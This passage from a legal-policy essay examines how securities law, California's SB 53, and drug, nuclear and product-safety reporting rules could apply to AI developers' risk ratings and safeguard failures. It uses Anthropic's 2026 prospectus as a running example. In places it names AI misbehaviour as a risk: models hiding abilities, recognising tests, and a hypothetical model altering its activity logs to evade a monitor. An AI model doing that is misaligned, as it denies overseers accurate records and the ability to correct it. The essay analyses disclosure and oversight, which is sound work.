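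The warning that safeguards "may fail to operate as intended" most resembles the one in *Alphabet*. Anthropic had found a safeguard that was not operating, fixed it, and then described such failures to investors as possible. But it also wrote in the same sentence that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had got around them before, so few investors could have concluded that the safeguards had always worked.

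The quoted passages do not name the four break-ins. A court would read the passages together with the rest of the prospectus, and a plain description of the incidents there would answer most of the objection. The court would also consider what investors could learn elsewhere. Anthropic had published accounts of the incidents, and the trade press had reported the higher rating by 17 August, when SC Media published *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In Alphabet's case, by contrast, the company had kept the fault secret.

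A warning can be true and still understate the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and treats most alignment problems as routine. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He is partly right. In its sentence on existential risk, Anthropic attributes the concern to people inside the company as well as to outside researchers and regulators, but doesn't tell investors how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

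Anthropic was more specific in its August risk report. The limitations it listed for its misalignment assessment included that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. An investor would have learned more about how the "low" rating could be wrong from that page of the contents list than from most of the warnings in the table.

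### From the share sale to the delay

The October prospectus was preliminary. Anthropic stated on its cover that the information was "not complete and may be changed", and companies normally amend such a document before the sale. The final version matters most to a court because it accompanied the sale. Trading began on 19 November, 24 days after the preliminary version came out, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed.

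Eleven days after trading began, Dario Amodei announced several safety measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make the trained model harder to steal. It had "recently paused" the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop quotes Amodei on the last two measures but describes the six-week delay as a delay to a release, not to training.

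Amodei said that no safety or security incident had led to the training delay. He explained that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company may have become less willing to accept the same level of risk. A rule triggered by incidents or changed ratings would not have required Anthropic to disclose the decision.

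The release pause is different, because Anthropic had tested its classifiers against its own standard and found that they fell short. In October it had told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The pause suggests that this had begun to happen, although the company responded by holding models back.

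The legal position depends on when Anthropic learned that the classifiers fell short, and "recently" is too vague to establish that. If staff knew before the sale and the final prospectus still described the problem as a possibility, an investor could call the warning a half-truth. If they found out on 20 November, the prospectus was accurate when investors bought their shares, and only the disputed duty to update could require further disclosure before the next report.

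The training delay may also have made another statement in the prospectus out of date. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors in October that it would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, it delayed a model unilaterally and said it would try a 14-day wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The two positions may be compatible, since a six-week delay is a small part of what Amodei wants from the industry. But investors who bought shares expecting no unilateral slowdown saw one within two weeks.

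News coverage of the delay relies on Amodei's essay and mentions no accompanying SEC filing. Form 8-K has no item for a delay in training or releasing a model, so Anthropic could choose whether to report the delay under "Other Events". It could have waited until its next periodic report to disclose the delay. Its first annual report is due at the end of March 2027.

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Even at the offering price, a rise of that size is worth about $100 billion:

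7% × $1.5 trillion = $105 billion

The delay may not explain all of this. Rumours about Anthropic and encryption had circulated over the weekend, and an opening price can reverse within hours. Still, investors bid up Anthropic's shares after it announced that some of its filters were not good enough for its stronger models, which shows a difficulty with using share prices to decide what counts as bad news about safety.

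### What a claimant would have to show

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of an investor or regulator bringing a claim over these warnings. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to meet several requirements, and the known facts would make most of them difficult to meet.

To sue under this rule, a claimant must have bought or sold Anthropic's securities, so being harmed by a misaligned model is not enough. The claimant must also identify a statement that was false or misleading when Anthropic made it, and show that the omitted fact was material. Anthropic would reply that it had not omitted the four break-ins, because it announced them weeks before publishing the prospectus. The timing of the classifier problem is a more promising basis for a claim, because the public first heard about the pause after the sale.

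The claimant must also show that Anthropic intended to deceive investors or was severely reckless about misleading them. The complaint must allege facts that support a strong inference of this, at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors in Alphabet could point to a memo that discussed the consequences of disclosure. Without similar evidence, a court might well conclude that Anthropic's lawyers had used cautious wording about a problem that engineers were still investigating.

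The claimant must also have relied on the statement. Courts usually presume this for a widely traded share, on the theory that public statements affect its price. Finally, the claimant must have lost money because of the deception, typically when the truth came out and the price dropped. On 30 November the price rose, so someone who bought at the offering would have had no loss from the announcement. Investors who sold between 19 and 30 November could say they missed the gain, like the shareholders in *Basic*, who sold before news of a merger. But they would still need to show that a misleading statement had kept the price down.

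A claim on these facts therefore looks weak. Unlike an investor, the SEC would not have to prove reliance or loss, but it would still have to show a misleading statement or a breach of its disclosure rules. Claims about the offering itself follow different rules, which do not require investors to prove intent.

Investors could have a strong case on different facts. Suppose a listed developer discovers in March that a model has been altering its own activity logs, and keeps this secret. In May it files a quarterly report stating that its risk factors have not materially changed, although one of them warns that models "may" evade monitoring. In August a newspaper reports the discovery and the shares fall 20%. Apart from the product, this case would resemble *Alphabet*. Investors could show when the company made the discovery, that its report was misleading and that they lost money, and the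 company's messages might show its motive. They could recover money for the August drop, but the public would have gone five months without the information.

### Does liability breed boilerplate?

Companies and their lawyers object that this kind of liability makes risk-factor disclosures worse. They argue that if any hypothetical warning might later look misleading, the safe course is to warn about everything, add that it may already have happened, and leave out details that could become wrong.

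Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They searched the reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then checked a random sample of 385 matches by hand and found that all but two concerned AI.

The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to over 43% for 2024. The share that mentioned it in the description of their business grew more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. For 2024, 26% of companies warned about AI without mentioning it in their business description, while 7% mentioned it there without warning about it. The warnings were mostly short, averaging 2.7 different sentences per company.

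Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues classified 444 sentences from the warnings of 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, though companies also wrote about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI. Many warnings were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

These results fit the boilerplate objection, but they do not show that liability is the cause. Most of the increase came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A bank or a property company may have good reason to worry about AI even if its own business does not involve AI, because a competitor or a fraudster could use it. The SEC was also pressing companies to be more specific about AI during these years. The study has no comparison group of companies that faced less liability, so it cannot separate these explanations.

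Anthropic's prospectus better illustrates how lawyers respond to cases like *Alphabet*. Readers learn from the phrase "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" that the risk has already come about, which is what the Ninth Circuit asked for, but not which safeguards failed, when, how often or with what result. Anthropic could also keep the same wording through ten more failures without making it false. The rule has therefore added almost nothing that would help anyone judge the risk.

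Dropping the liability would be a poor remedy, since companies could then describe known failures as possibilities without any consequence. A legislature could instead reward developers for being specific, as US law already does for forecasts. In 1995 Congress protected companies from some lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, provided the predictions come with "meaningful" cautionary statements. Courts generally don't count boilerplate as meaningful. The protection does not cover initial public offerings.

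An AI law could offer a similar bargain for risk assessments. It would protect a developer from claims that its earlier general warnings had been misleading if the developer promptly disclosed a failure, with its date, the safeguard involved and the effect on its rating. Vague wording such as "may in the future again" would not qualify. The protection should not extend to anyone who had first concealed the failure, or companies would stay silent until a newspaper called and then disclose the details to gain protection.

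## Liability for an opinion about risk

A court can find out whether a filter against biological-weapon requests is on or off. It is harder to show that a risk rating of "low" is false, because the rating is an opinion and honest experts may disagree with it. If developers were liable only for false statements of fact, they could avoid liability for almost any rating by stating it as a belief.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is the leading case on when an opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare supplied medicines to people in nursing homes. In the registration statement for a share offering, it wrote that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares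 then sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers false or misleading registration statements. They did not accuse Omnicare of lying but argued that it was liable because its opinion had turned out to be wrong.

The Court rejected that argument. Adding "I think" to "the coffee is hot" turns a statement of fact into an opinion that the speaker admits could be mistaken. A sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact if it turns out to be wrong. A developer that honestly rated a risk "low" would therefore not be liable under this test just because a catastrophe followed.

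### Three ways an opinion can mislead

The Court left investors three ways to challenge an opinion. Suppose a developer writes in its IPO prospectus, "We believe the risk that our models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment is low."

A developer that says the risk is low is liable if it does not believe this, because anyone who states an opinion also states as fact that they hold it. If the executives who approved the sentence had privately agreed that the risk was "moderate", the sentence would misstate their view. But the Court added in a footnote that an opinion the speaker did not believe creates no liability if it happens to be correct. Although a court can check whether a company's contracts were lawful, it has no similar way to check whether the chance of a catastrophe was low, so the executives could argue that they had been right by accident.

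The developer is also liable if it supports its opinion with a false fact. It might write that the risk is low "because our monitors check everything our models do inside the company", when one of the monitors had been off for months. Under Section 11, it would be liable even if its executives believed the monitor was working. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly supported its risk rating for known biological weapons by citing filters that were off for contractors. Section 11 did not apply, because Anthropic was private then and did not publish the rating in a registration statement.

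Finally, an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis. Investors expect an opinion in a registration statement to rest on a real inquiry and to fit what the company knows. The Court gave the examples of a company that says its conduct is lawful without consulting a lawyer, and one that says so despite its lawyers' contrary advice.

This does not require a company to report every disagreement. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, the Court wrote, the company could leave out the doubts even if the junior lawyer later proved right. Our developer could stay silent about one sceptic among seven reviewers. It would be more likely to be liable if most of the reviewers had objected, or if the sceptic ran the team that tests for misalignment. In August 2026 senior people at Anthropic disagreed about the rating, but the company chose the more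 worrying one and published an account of the dispute, so there was little anyone could call misleading.

A failed test can matter more than a dissenting reviewer. Suppose the developer's best test for hidden goals stopped working, and its risk rating now rests mainly on a staff survey. An investor who read only the word "low" would probably assume the evidence was better. The developer could avoid liability by describing the survey, because the Court said a company need only disclose the basis for its opinion or make clear how tentative the opinion is. Anthropic's February report described the staff survey behind its rating for automated research. METR found that evidence inadequate, but the report had disclosed it.

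Justice Scalia disagreed with this part of the decision, arguing that someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgement of how much investigation is enough. The expert's opinion therefore implies only that the expert thought the investigation adequate. His objection has some force for AI, because evaluators have not agreed on which tests would justify a rating of "low". The majority replied that a company has knowledge of its own business that investors lack. That is even more true of a developer whose tests and usage records nobody else can see.

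Another footnote gives developers a reason to be vague. The Court compared an executive who says she believes the company has "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" with one who says she believes it has enough to meet demand. A reasonable person would assume that the executive who gave a number had investigated more carefully. By the same reasoning, a developer that puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 implies a more careful investigation than one that calls it "low", and is more exposed to liability if it never did that work.

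### Who has to prove what

Investors can prove a claim more easily under Section 11 than under Rule 10b-5 because they do not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, and usually do not have to show that they relied on the statement. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* bars claims by buyers who already knew the truth. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defense.

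Because Rule 10b-5 requires intent or severe recklessness, a developer that was honest but careless about its rating would not normally be liable. Investors must also prove that the falsehood caused them a loss, and in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying too much for a share is not enough. If a developer hid a serious risk for years and no accident or leak ever revealed it, investors would have no claim, however reckless the developer had been.

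Section 11 reverses the burden of proof on this point. The company can reduce the damages by proving that the share price fell for some other reason. Damages also depend on the offering price. Anthropic's buyers could recover nothing under Section 11 unless the price fell below the $83 they paid in the offering. If it fell to $70 because investors learned that a statement in the prospectus had been misleading, the maximum would be:

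($83 − $70) × 980 million shares = $12.7 billion

This unrealistically assumes that every share still belonged to a buyer who could sue, but even a small fraction of that sum would worry a company's lawyers.

Section 11 is much less useful for revised assessments. It applies to the registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect, so a developer whose staff changed their minds a week later would not be liable for the old rating. It also doesn't cover a risk report or system card published separately. Rule 10b-5 can cover those documents, and the Ninth Circuit has applied the *Omnicare* test to claims under that rule since 2017.

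A misalignment rating does not fit neatly within the 1995 safe harbour for forward-looking statements. The safe harbour protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false, even if the company gave no meaningful warnings. But it mainly covers financial projections, business plans and statements about future economic performance, and the part of a rating that describes existing safeguards is not a forecast.

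The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* also limits the protection to companies already subject to SEC reporting, so OpenAI could not have used it in 2026. It excludes initial public offerings too, so a private or newly listed developer would have to rely on "bespeaks caution", an older judge-made doctrine under which clear warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that both public and private companies can use this defence.

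### California's ban on false statements about risk

California's SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own safety framework. The ban does not depend on investors and applies to both listed and private companies. Its wording is broad enough to cover an interview as well as a published report.

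SB 53 exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its rating but had ignored obvious evidence against it would therefore not be excused. On this point SB 53 is stricter than Rule 10b-5 and more lenient than Section 11.

The penalties are small. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban covers smaller ones too. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, contrast SB 53 with an earlier bill, vetoed by the governor, that focused on making developers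 liable for harm their systems cause. The California State Senate has confirmed that SB 53 creates no new liability of that kind, so a developer can be fined under it for misdescribing a risk, but victims cannot use it to sue if the risk comes about.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Public statements that reach investors | The registration statement | Statements about catastrophic risk, its management or the safety framework |
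| Who can sue | Investors who bought or sold; the SEC | Buyers of the registered shares | California's attorney general |
| State of mind | Intent or severe recklessness | Irrelevant for the company | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable |
| Loss | Investors must prove the falsehood caused it | The company can prove another cause | Not required |
| Money at stake | Investors' losses, or SEC penalties | Losses measured from the offering price | Up to $1 million per violation |

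SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to withdraw a rating it no longer believes. A court might decide that the developer made the statement only once, on the day it published the report. But if an executive repeated "very low" in an interview after staff had concluded the risk was "low", that would be a new statement and hard to defend as made in good faith. The ban on false or misleading statements therefore stops a developer from repeating an outdated assessment but does not require it to disclose that the assessment has changed.

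### When one set of records contradicts another

Documents that AI developers write for regulators may also become evidence in securities cases. Pao and colleagues warn of this "dual misrepresentation risk" and illustrate it with Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, though it had to tell federal and state regulators what had really happened. The full account became public after California suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a federal court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let important parts of an investor lawsuit proceed.

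Investors could use a developer's confidential summaries for California in the same way. If a developer described the risk from internal use as "moderate" in a summary but "low" in its prospectus, investors could cite the difference as evidence that it knew the prospectus understated the risk. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, but that probably would not stop investors from demanding the company's own copy once a lawsuit had begun. Pao and colleagues think investors could also use the quarterly internal reports that Connecticut requires. Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington (2026), in *Market Trends 2025/26*, advise companies to keep their SEC filings, earnings calls, websites and marketing consistent.

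In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The case tested what happens when internal security assessments contradict public claims. Hackers had hidden malicious code in one of the company's products, which many government agencies used. A security statement on the company's website described strong passwords and tight control over access to its systems, but its employees had repeatedly reported otherwise. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023) alleges that the problems dated back at least to the company's public offering in October 2018 and continued until it announced the attack in December 2020.

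In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case but let the fraud claim over the website statement continue, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that specific claims about passwords and access contradicted what staff knew. The company had written the statement mainly for customers, but the claim could still proceed because investors could read it too. The same reasoning could apply to a system card.

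The judge dismissed the claims over press releases and blog posts, in which SolarWinds had praised its commitment to security in general terms. Lawyers call such statements "puffery", meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The judge also found the company's risk disclosures adequate because they already described the danger in severe terms, and he noted that more detailed warnings could help attackers.

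The SEC dropped its remaining claims on 20 November 2025. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision was an exercise of the agency's discretion and does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No appeals court reviewed the 2024 ruling, so other judges can disagree with it. Still, a lawyer advising an AI developer would notice that the ruling let claims over the specific statement proceed but dismissed those over the vague ones.

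### Does liability make assessments more honest?

The case for liability starts from the fact that anyone can write "low". A developer gains customers and avoids delays by publishing a reassuring rating, and outsiders can rarely check it. The rating is more credible if a false one would be expensive, which requires:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the false rating

Suppose a developer would lose $10 million in sales by honestly revising its assessment, and would have a 20% chance of being caught if it kept quiet. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter it from concealing the change. SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation falls far short, though damage to the company's reputation might make up some of the difference.

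Critics reply that liability encourages companies to say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives developers a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since any statement might later look false. Another thinks that saying nothing in interviews or online posts is probably safer still. In the Cruise case, the court let investors sue over the term "Level 4", which has a technical definition, but not over "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues' legal advice is already that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements. That advice is sensible for a client, but following it would make ratings even less informative than they are now.

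Companies might also respond to liability by testing less or keeping fewer records, which would protect them more under some laws than others. Under Rule 10b-5, a developer that never ran a test cannot have known the result, although deliberately avoiding bad news may count as recklessness. Under Section 11, ignorance does not protect the company, and failing to make the inquiry that investors would expect can make an opinion misleading. SB 53's requirement that a statement be reasonable should have a similar effect. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage testing under rules that depend on what the company knew.

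Liability could also lead companies to keep fewer records, which is harder to prevent. In August, Anthropic published an account of its staff's disagreements. Few lawyers would advise a company that expected to be sued to do the same. Staff who know that their doubts may be read out in court may raise them in conversation instead of in writing.

In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court was not persuaded by the same objection. It saw no sign that liability for misleading facts had stopped companies from giving investors useful information, and it reasoned that sellers have to say something good about their product to sell it. That argument works well for profits but less well for catastrophic risk, because a developer can sell its models without ever estimating the chance of a disaster.

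Research on ordinary financial disclosure suggests that the risk of being sued discourages companies from sharing information. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies published more forecasts after Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, and that the increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures and found that they gave investors less information after being sued.

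Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), by contrast, found that companies published more forecasts when legal changes raised the risk of lawsuits and fewer when legal changes lowered it. Most of the difference came from forecasts of bad news. A likely reason is that investors tend to sue after a sudden fall in the share price, and an early warning makes the fall less sudden.

This last result is encouraging for a rule on revised assessments, which are often bad news too. But a company that expects poor earnings has little to gain by delaying disclosure, because investors will see the figures within weeks, while a developer whose misalignment assessment has worsened may be able to delay indefinitely.

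Companies have no statutory safe harbour for what they say in public offerings. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that this exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of managers' projections at that stage. Hers was a policy argument, not an experimental result, and investors may be better off without some of those projections. If she is right, a developer facing strict liability for a voluntary risk estimate would probably leave it out. That is a reason to make the estimate compulsory before making developers liable for it. Since SB 53 does not require a rating, developers can still safely publish a vague summary.

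### Protecting candour and punishing delay

The protection suggested earlier for developers that promptly disclose a failed safeguard could also cover those that openly revise a rating. US courts already have a similar rule that stops accident victims from using a later repair to prove that the owner had been careless. Without it, owners might leave a broken stair unrepaired to avoid looking guilty. Under the extended protection, nobody could use a published revision to prove that the earlier rating had been false or dishonest, but a claimant could still use the underlying test results and messages. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the old and new ratings, the reason for the change and the date its staff first saw the evidence.

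Protecting developers that revise their assessments promptly would work best if penalties also grew with delay. A flat fine gives a developer that has missed the deadline no further reason to hurry. Under the 30-day limit considered earlier, disclosure of Anthropic's missing contractor filters would have been 71 days late. At a hypothetical $1 million a day, the penalty would have been $71 million. A developer that saw only a 20% chance of being caught would still have faced an expected penalty of $14.2 million, more than the gain in the example above.

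Both measures depend on somebody finding out when the staff changed their minds. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* predicts that California will rely on whistleblowers to learn whether developers comply with SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the Act, which would include a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. These employees would probably know if an executive kept repeating a rating that the company had abandoned.

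Whistleblowers have little incentive to come forward. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that those who sue under SB 53 can obtain only court orders and their lawyers' fees. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Copying that formula into SB 53 would achieve little unless California also raised its penalties, because the law caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million.

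The late amendments also removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. Yet while Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off, the contractors who rated its models' answers were more likely than most employees to notice a model answering questions it should have refused.

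## Reporting triggers in drug, nuclear and product safety law

Companies that test drugs, run nuclear plants or sell consumer goods must tell a regulator when they learn that something may be unsafe, often before anyone has come to harm. This duty does not depend on what they have told investors. It applies even to a company that has never described a safeguard to investors and therefore cannot have misled them about it.

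### Drug trials: a finding that suggests a significant risk

A company testing a new drug on people gives the doctors who run the trial an investigator brochure, which lists the drug's known risks. The US regulation *§ 312.32 IND safety reporting* (eCFR) requires the company to report a serious reaction that the drug may have caused if the brochure does not list it or lists only something milder. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, the company must report a case of liver tissue death that the drug may have caused. The company must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a listed serious reaction.

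The company must also report findings from other studies, animal tests or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people taking the drug, even if others did the research. Such a finding would ordinarily lead the company to change the trial, the brochure or the consent form.

The company does not have to prove that the drug caused a reaction. It needs evidence that suggests a causal link, and how much it needs depends on how often the same thing happens without the drug. A single torn tendon can be enough. Suppose (with invented figures) that 1 in 10,000 people tears a tendon in a given year, and 500 people take the drug for a year. If the drug has no effect, the expected number of tears is:

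500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05

One tear is then 20 times the expected number. But if the patients have a disease that puts 5% of them in hospital every year, the company would expect 25 hospital stays, and a 26th would be almost no evidence that the drug was responsible. For common problems like this, the company has to compare patients who take the drug with patients who do not.

The company has 15 calendar days to report after it determines that the information qualifies. If an unexpected reaction kills a patient or puts one at immediate risk of death, the company has seven calendar days from when it first receives the information. The 15-day period also ran from first receipt until FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) changed the rule. The change gave companies more time to assess the information and some room to delay, though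 they must still review safety information promptly.

A drug company sends its safety reports to the FDA and to every doctor running its trials of the drug, since those doctors have patients taking it. The public usually hears nothing at this stage. The closest equivalent for AI would be to notify the hospitals, banks and software firms that have given a model access to their systems. They could act on a warning too sensitive to publish. A drug company can also file a report without admitting that the drug caused harm, which removes one reason to delay reporting.

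In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal prosecutors later alleged that earlier patients had suffered toxic effects serious enough to warrant ending the trial, and that reports to the FDA had misrepresented those effects. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington settled for a little over $500,000 each.

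### Nuclear plants: a condition nobody analysed

Before a nuclear plant can run, its owner has to analyse how it would cope with a range of possible accidents. A plant state that the analysis did not cover is an "unanalyzed condition". eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the owner to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours if such a condition "significantly degrades plant safety", even when nothing has leaked or caught fire.

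A nuclear plant may have two sets of shutdown equipment with a fire barrier between them, so that one fire cannot destroy both. The owner must report a missing barrier, but need not report missing protective wrapping on one set if the other is safely in a different fire area. Both examples come from the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2024). Under the guidelines, owners may use engineering judgement and need not report minor variations or faults in single pieces of equipment. The rule once covered any condition outside the plant's design basis, but the NRC proposed dropping that wording because it led to reports of little safety significance.

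A neighbouring clause covers seriously degraded safety barriers, such as the metal casing around nuclear fuel. At one plant, staff had estimated that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed. After shutting down, they found holes in about 300, where metal debris from earlier repairs had worn through the casing. The owner had to report this partly because the number was so far above the estimate.

The NRC's guidance also covers an owner that first concludes its equipment would still work and later concludes that it would not. The eight hours to report then start when the owner reaches the second conclusion. This closely resembles a revised AI assessment. Under the same rule, a developer would have eight hours from the moment its new analysis showed a significantly higher risk, even if the old rating had been reasonable. The guidance sets no fixed limit on how long the new analysis may take, though the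 time should reflect how serious the problem could be.

A nuclear plant owner must report a qualifying condition even if it has already ended, as long as it existed within the three years before its discovery. The owner has much less time to report than a listed company filing a Form 8-K, but the reports still become public. The NRC normally posts them on its website by the next business day, according to *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), an NRC staff paper.

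The industry considers some of this reporting wasteful. In 2018 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to abolish all non-emergency notifications. Furstenau proposed dropping six of the triggers but keeping the one for unanalyzed conditions. The estimated net benefit was only $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule, and one staff member formally objected that the change would make the agency less open. The NRC was also planning a wider rewrite of its oversight rules, due to be final in March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

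A separate rule covers defects in nuclear plants and their parts, and it applies to suppliers as well as owners. eCFR's *§ 21.21 Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives a company 60 days from discovering a possible defect to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If the company needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days, describing the problem and giving a completion date for the evaluation. Once the evaluation confirms a defect, staff have five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a full written report.

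A company can therefore take its time over a difficult question, but it must disclose the question within 60 days. The SEC's rule on cyberattacks sets no such limit.

The best-known penalty in this field was for false reassurance, not late notification. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. A few months earlier, the plant's operator had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection. The operator paid the NRC $5.45 million in 2005, and the next year it agreed to pay another $28 million and admitted that its employees had misled the agency about the plant's safety.

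### Consumer products: information that reasonably supports a conclusion

Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC (2019), the Consumer Product Safety Commission's interpretation of the law, tells companies not to wait for an injury or for "complete or accurate risk estimates".

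A company may have to report a defective product without knowing why it fails. The CPSC gives the example of a garage fan that should switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level but does not. The fan is defective because people rely on it, even if no one knows why it fails. A sharp knife is dangerous but not defective, because it has to be sharp to be useful.

The company must report within 24 hours of having enough information. If it is unsure, it can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the CPSC treats the company as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. It also treats the company as knowing what any employee knew, if that employee could have appreciated its significance, so managers cannot delay the deadline by not reading what staff send them.

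The report goes to the CPSC, which doesn't routinely release it until its staff have made a preliminary finding about the hazard. The agency must usually give 15 days' notice before it publicises information that identifies the manufacturer, according to a copy of the regulations from CustomsMobile. The public may therefore learn of a defect only when the company announces a recall.

Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of portable air conditioners, allegedly knew of about 16 fires in July 2010 but reported only two to the CPSC that November. At least 12 more fires followed, and the company sent no further information until June 2021, according to Crowell's *When Silence Speaks*. It later pleaded guilty. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) lists an $8 million fine, $395,786 in restitution and a $16 million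 civil penalty, and reports that the company closed. But according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Second Corporate Plea Agreement for CPSA Reporting Violation* (2025), the settlement required the company to pay only $100,000 of the civil penalty.

Fixing a product quietly does not excuse a company from reporting the problem on time. The bicycle-parts maker Shimano agreed in March 2026 to pay $11.5 million over a late report about its cranksets. Venable (2026) writes of the case that improving a design before reporting the problem may feel responsible to the company but can look like delay to the regulator. Anthropic likewise fixed a gap in its biological-weapon filters months before disclosing it.

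The maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations is $17.15 million (Mondaq, *CPSC Compliance*), far more than the $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But it does not deter everyone. The treadmill maker Johnson Health Tech settled for $16.875 million in August 2026, having already paid two penalties for similar failures (Feldman, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026). Enforcement is also uneven. The CPSC reached only two penalty settlements in fiscal 2025 (Arnold & Porter, *Shimano Agrees to Settle CPSC Late-Reporting Charges*, 2026).

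### How much evidence is enough

The three triggers require very different amounts of evidence, and none depends on a numerical probability of harm. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's monitor should miss only a tenth of a model's attempts to alter its activity log. An engineer finds one altered log that the monitor did not flag.

Under the product-safety standard, this might be enough to start a 10-day investigation, and the CPSC advises companies to report when in doubt. Under the drug standard, staff would ask how often a sound monitor fails in the same way. If a sound monitor misses one altered log in ten, a single miss means little, so staff might test the monitor with 10 altered logs. If it missed five or more, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a sound monitor would do that in only about one in 600 such tests. Under the nuclear standard, the developer could wait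 until its analysis showed that the monitor missed half of all attempts and that the risk was five times as high, and would then have eight hours to report.

The nuclear standard would produce the fewest false alarms, but it gives the most control to whoever decides that the analysis is complete. The product standard would produce the most false alarms, which do less harm when the developer reports to a regulator in confidence than when it has to announce every suspicion to its customers. A legislature could therefore reasonably set a low threshold for telling the regulator and a higher one for telling the public.

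### The six AI cases

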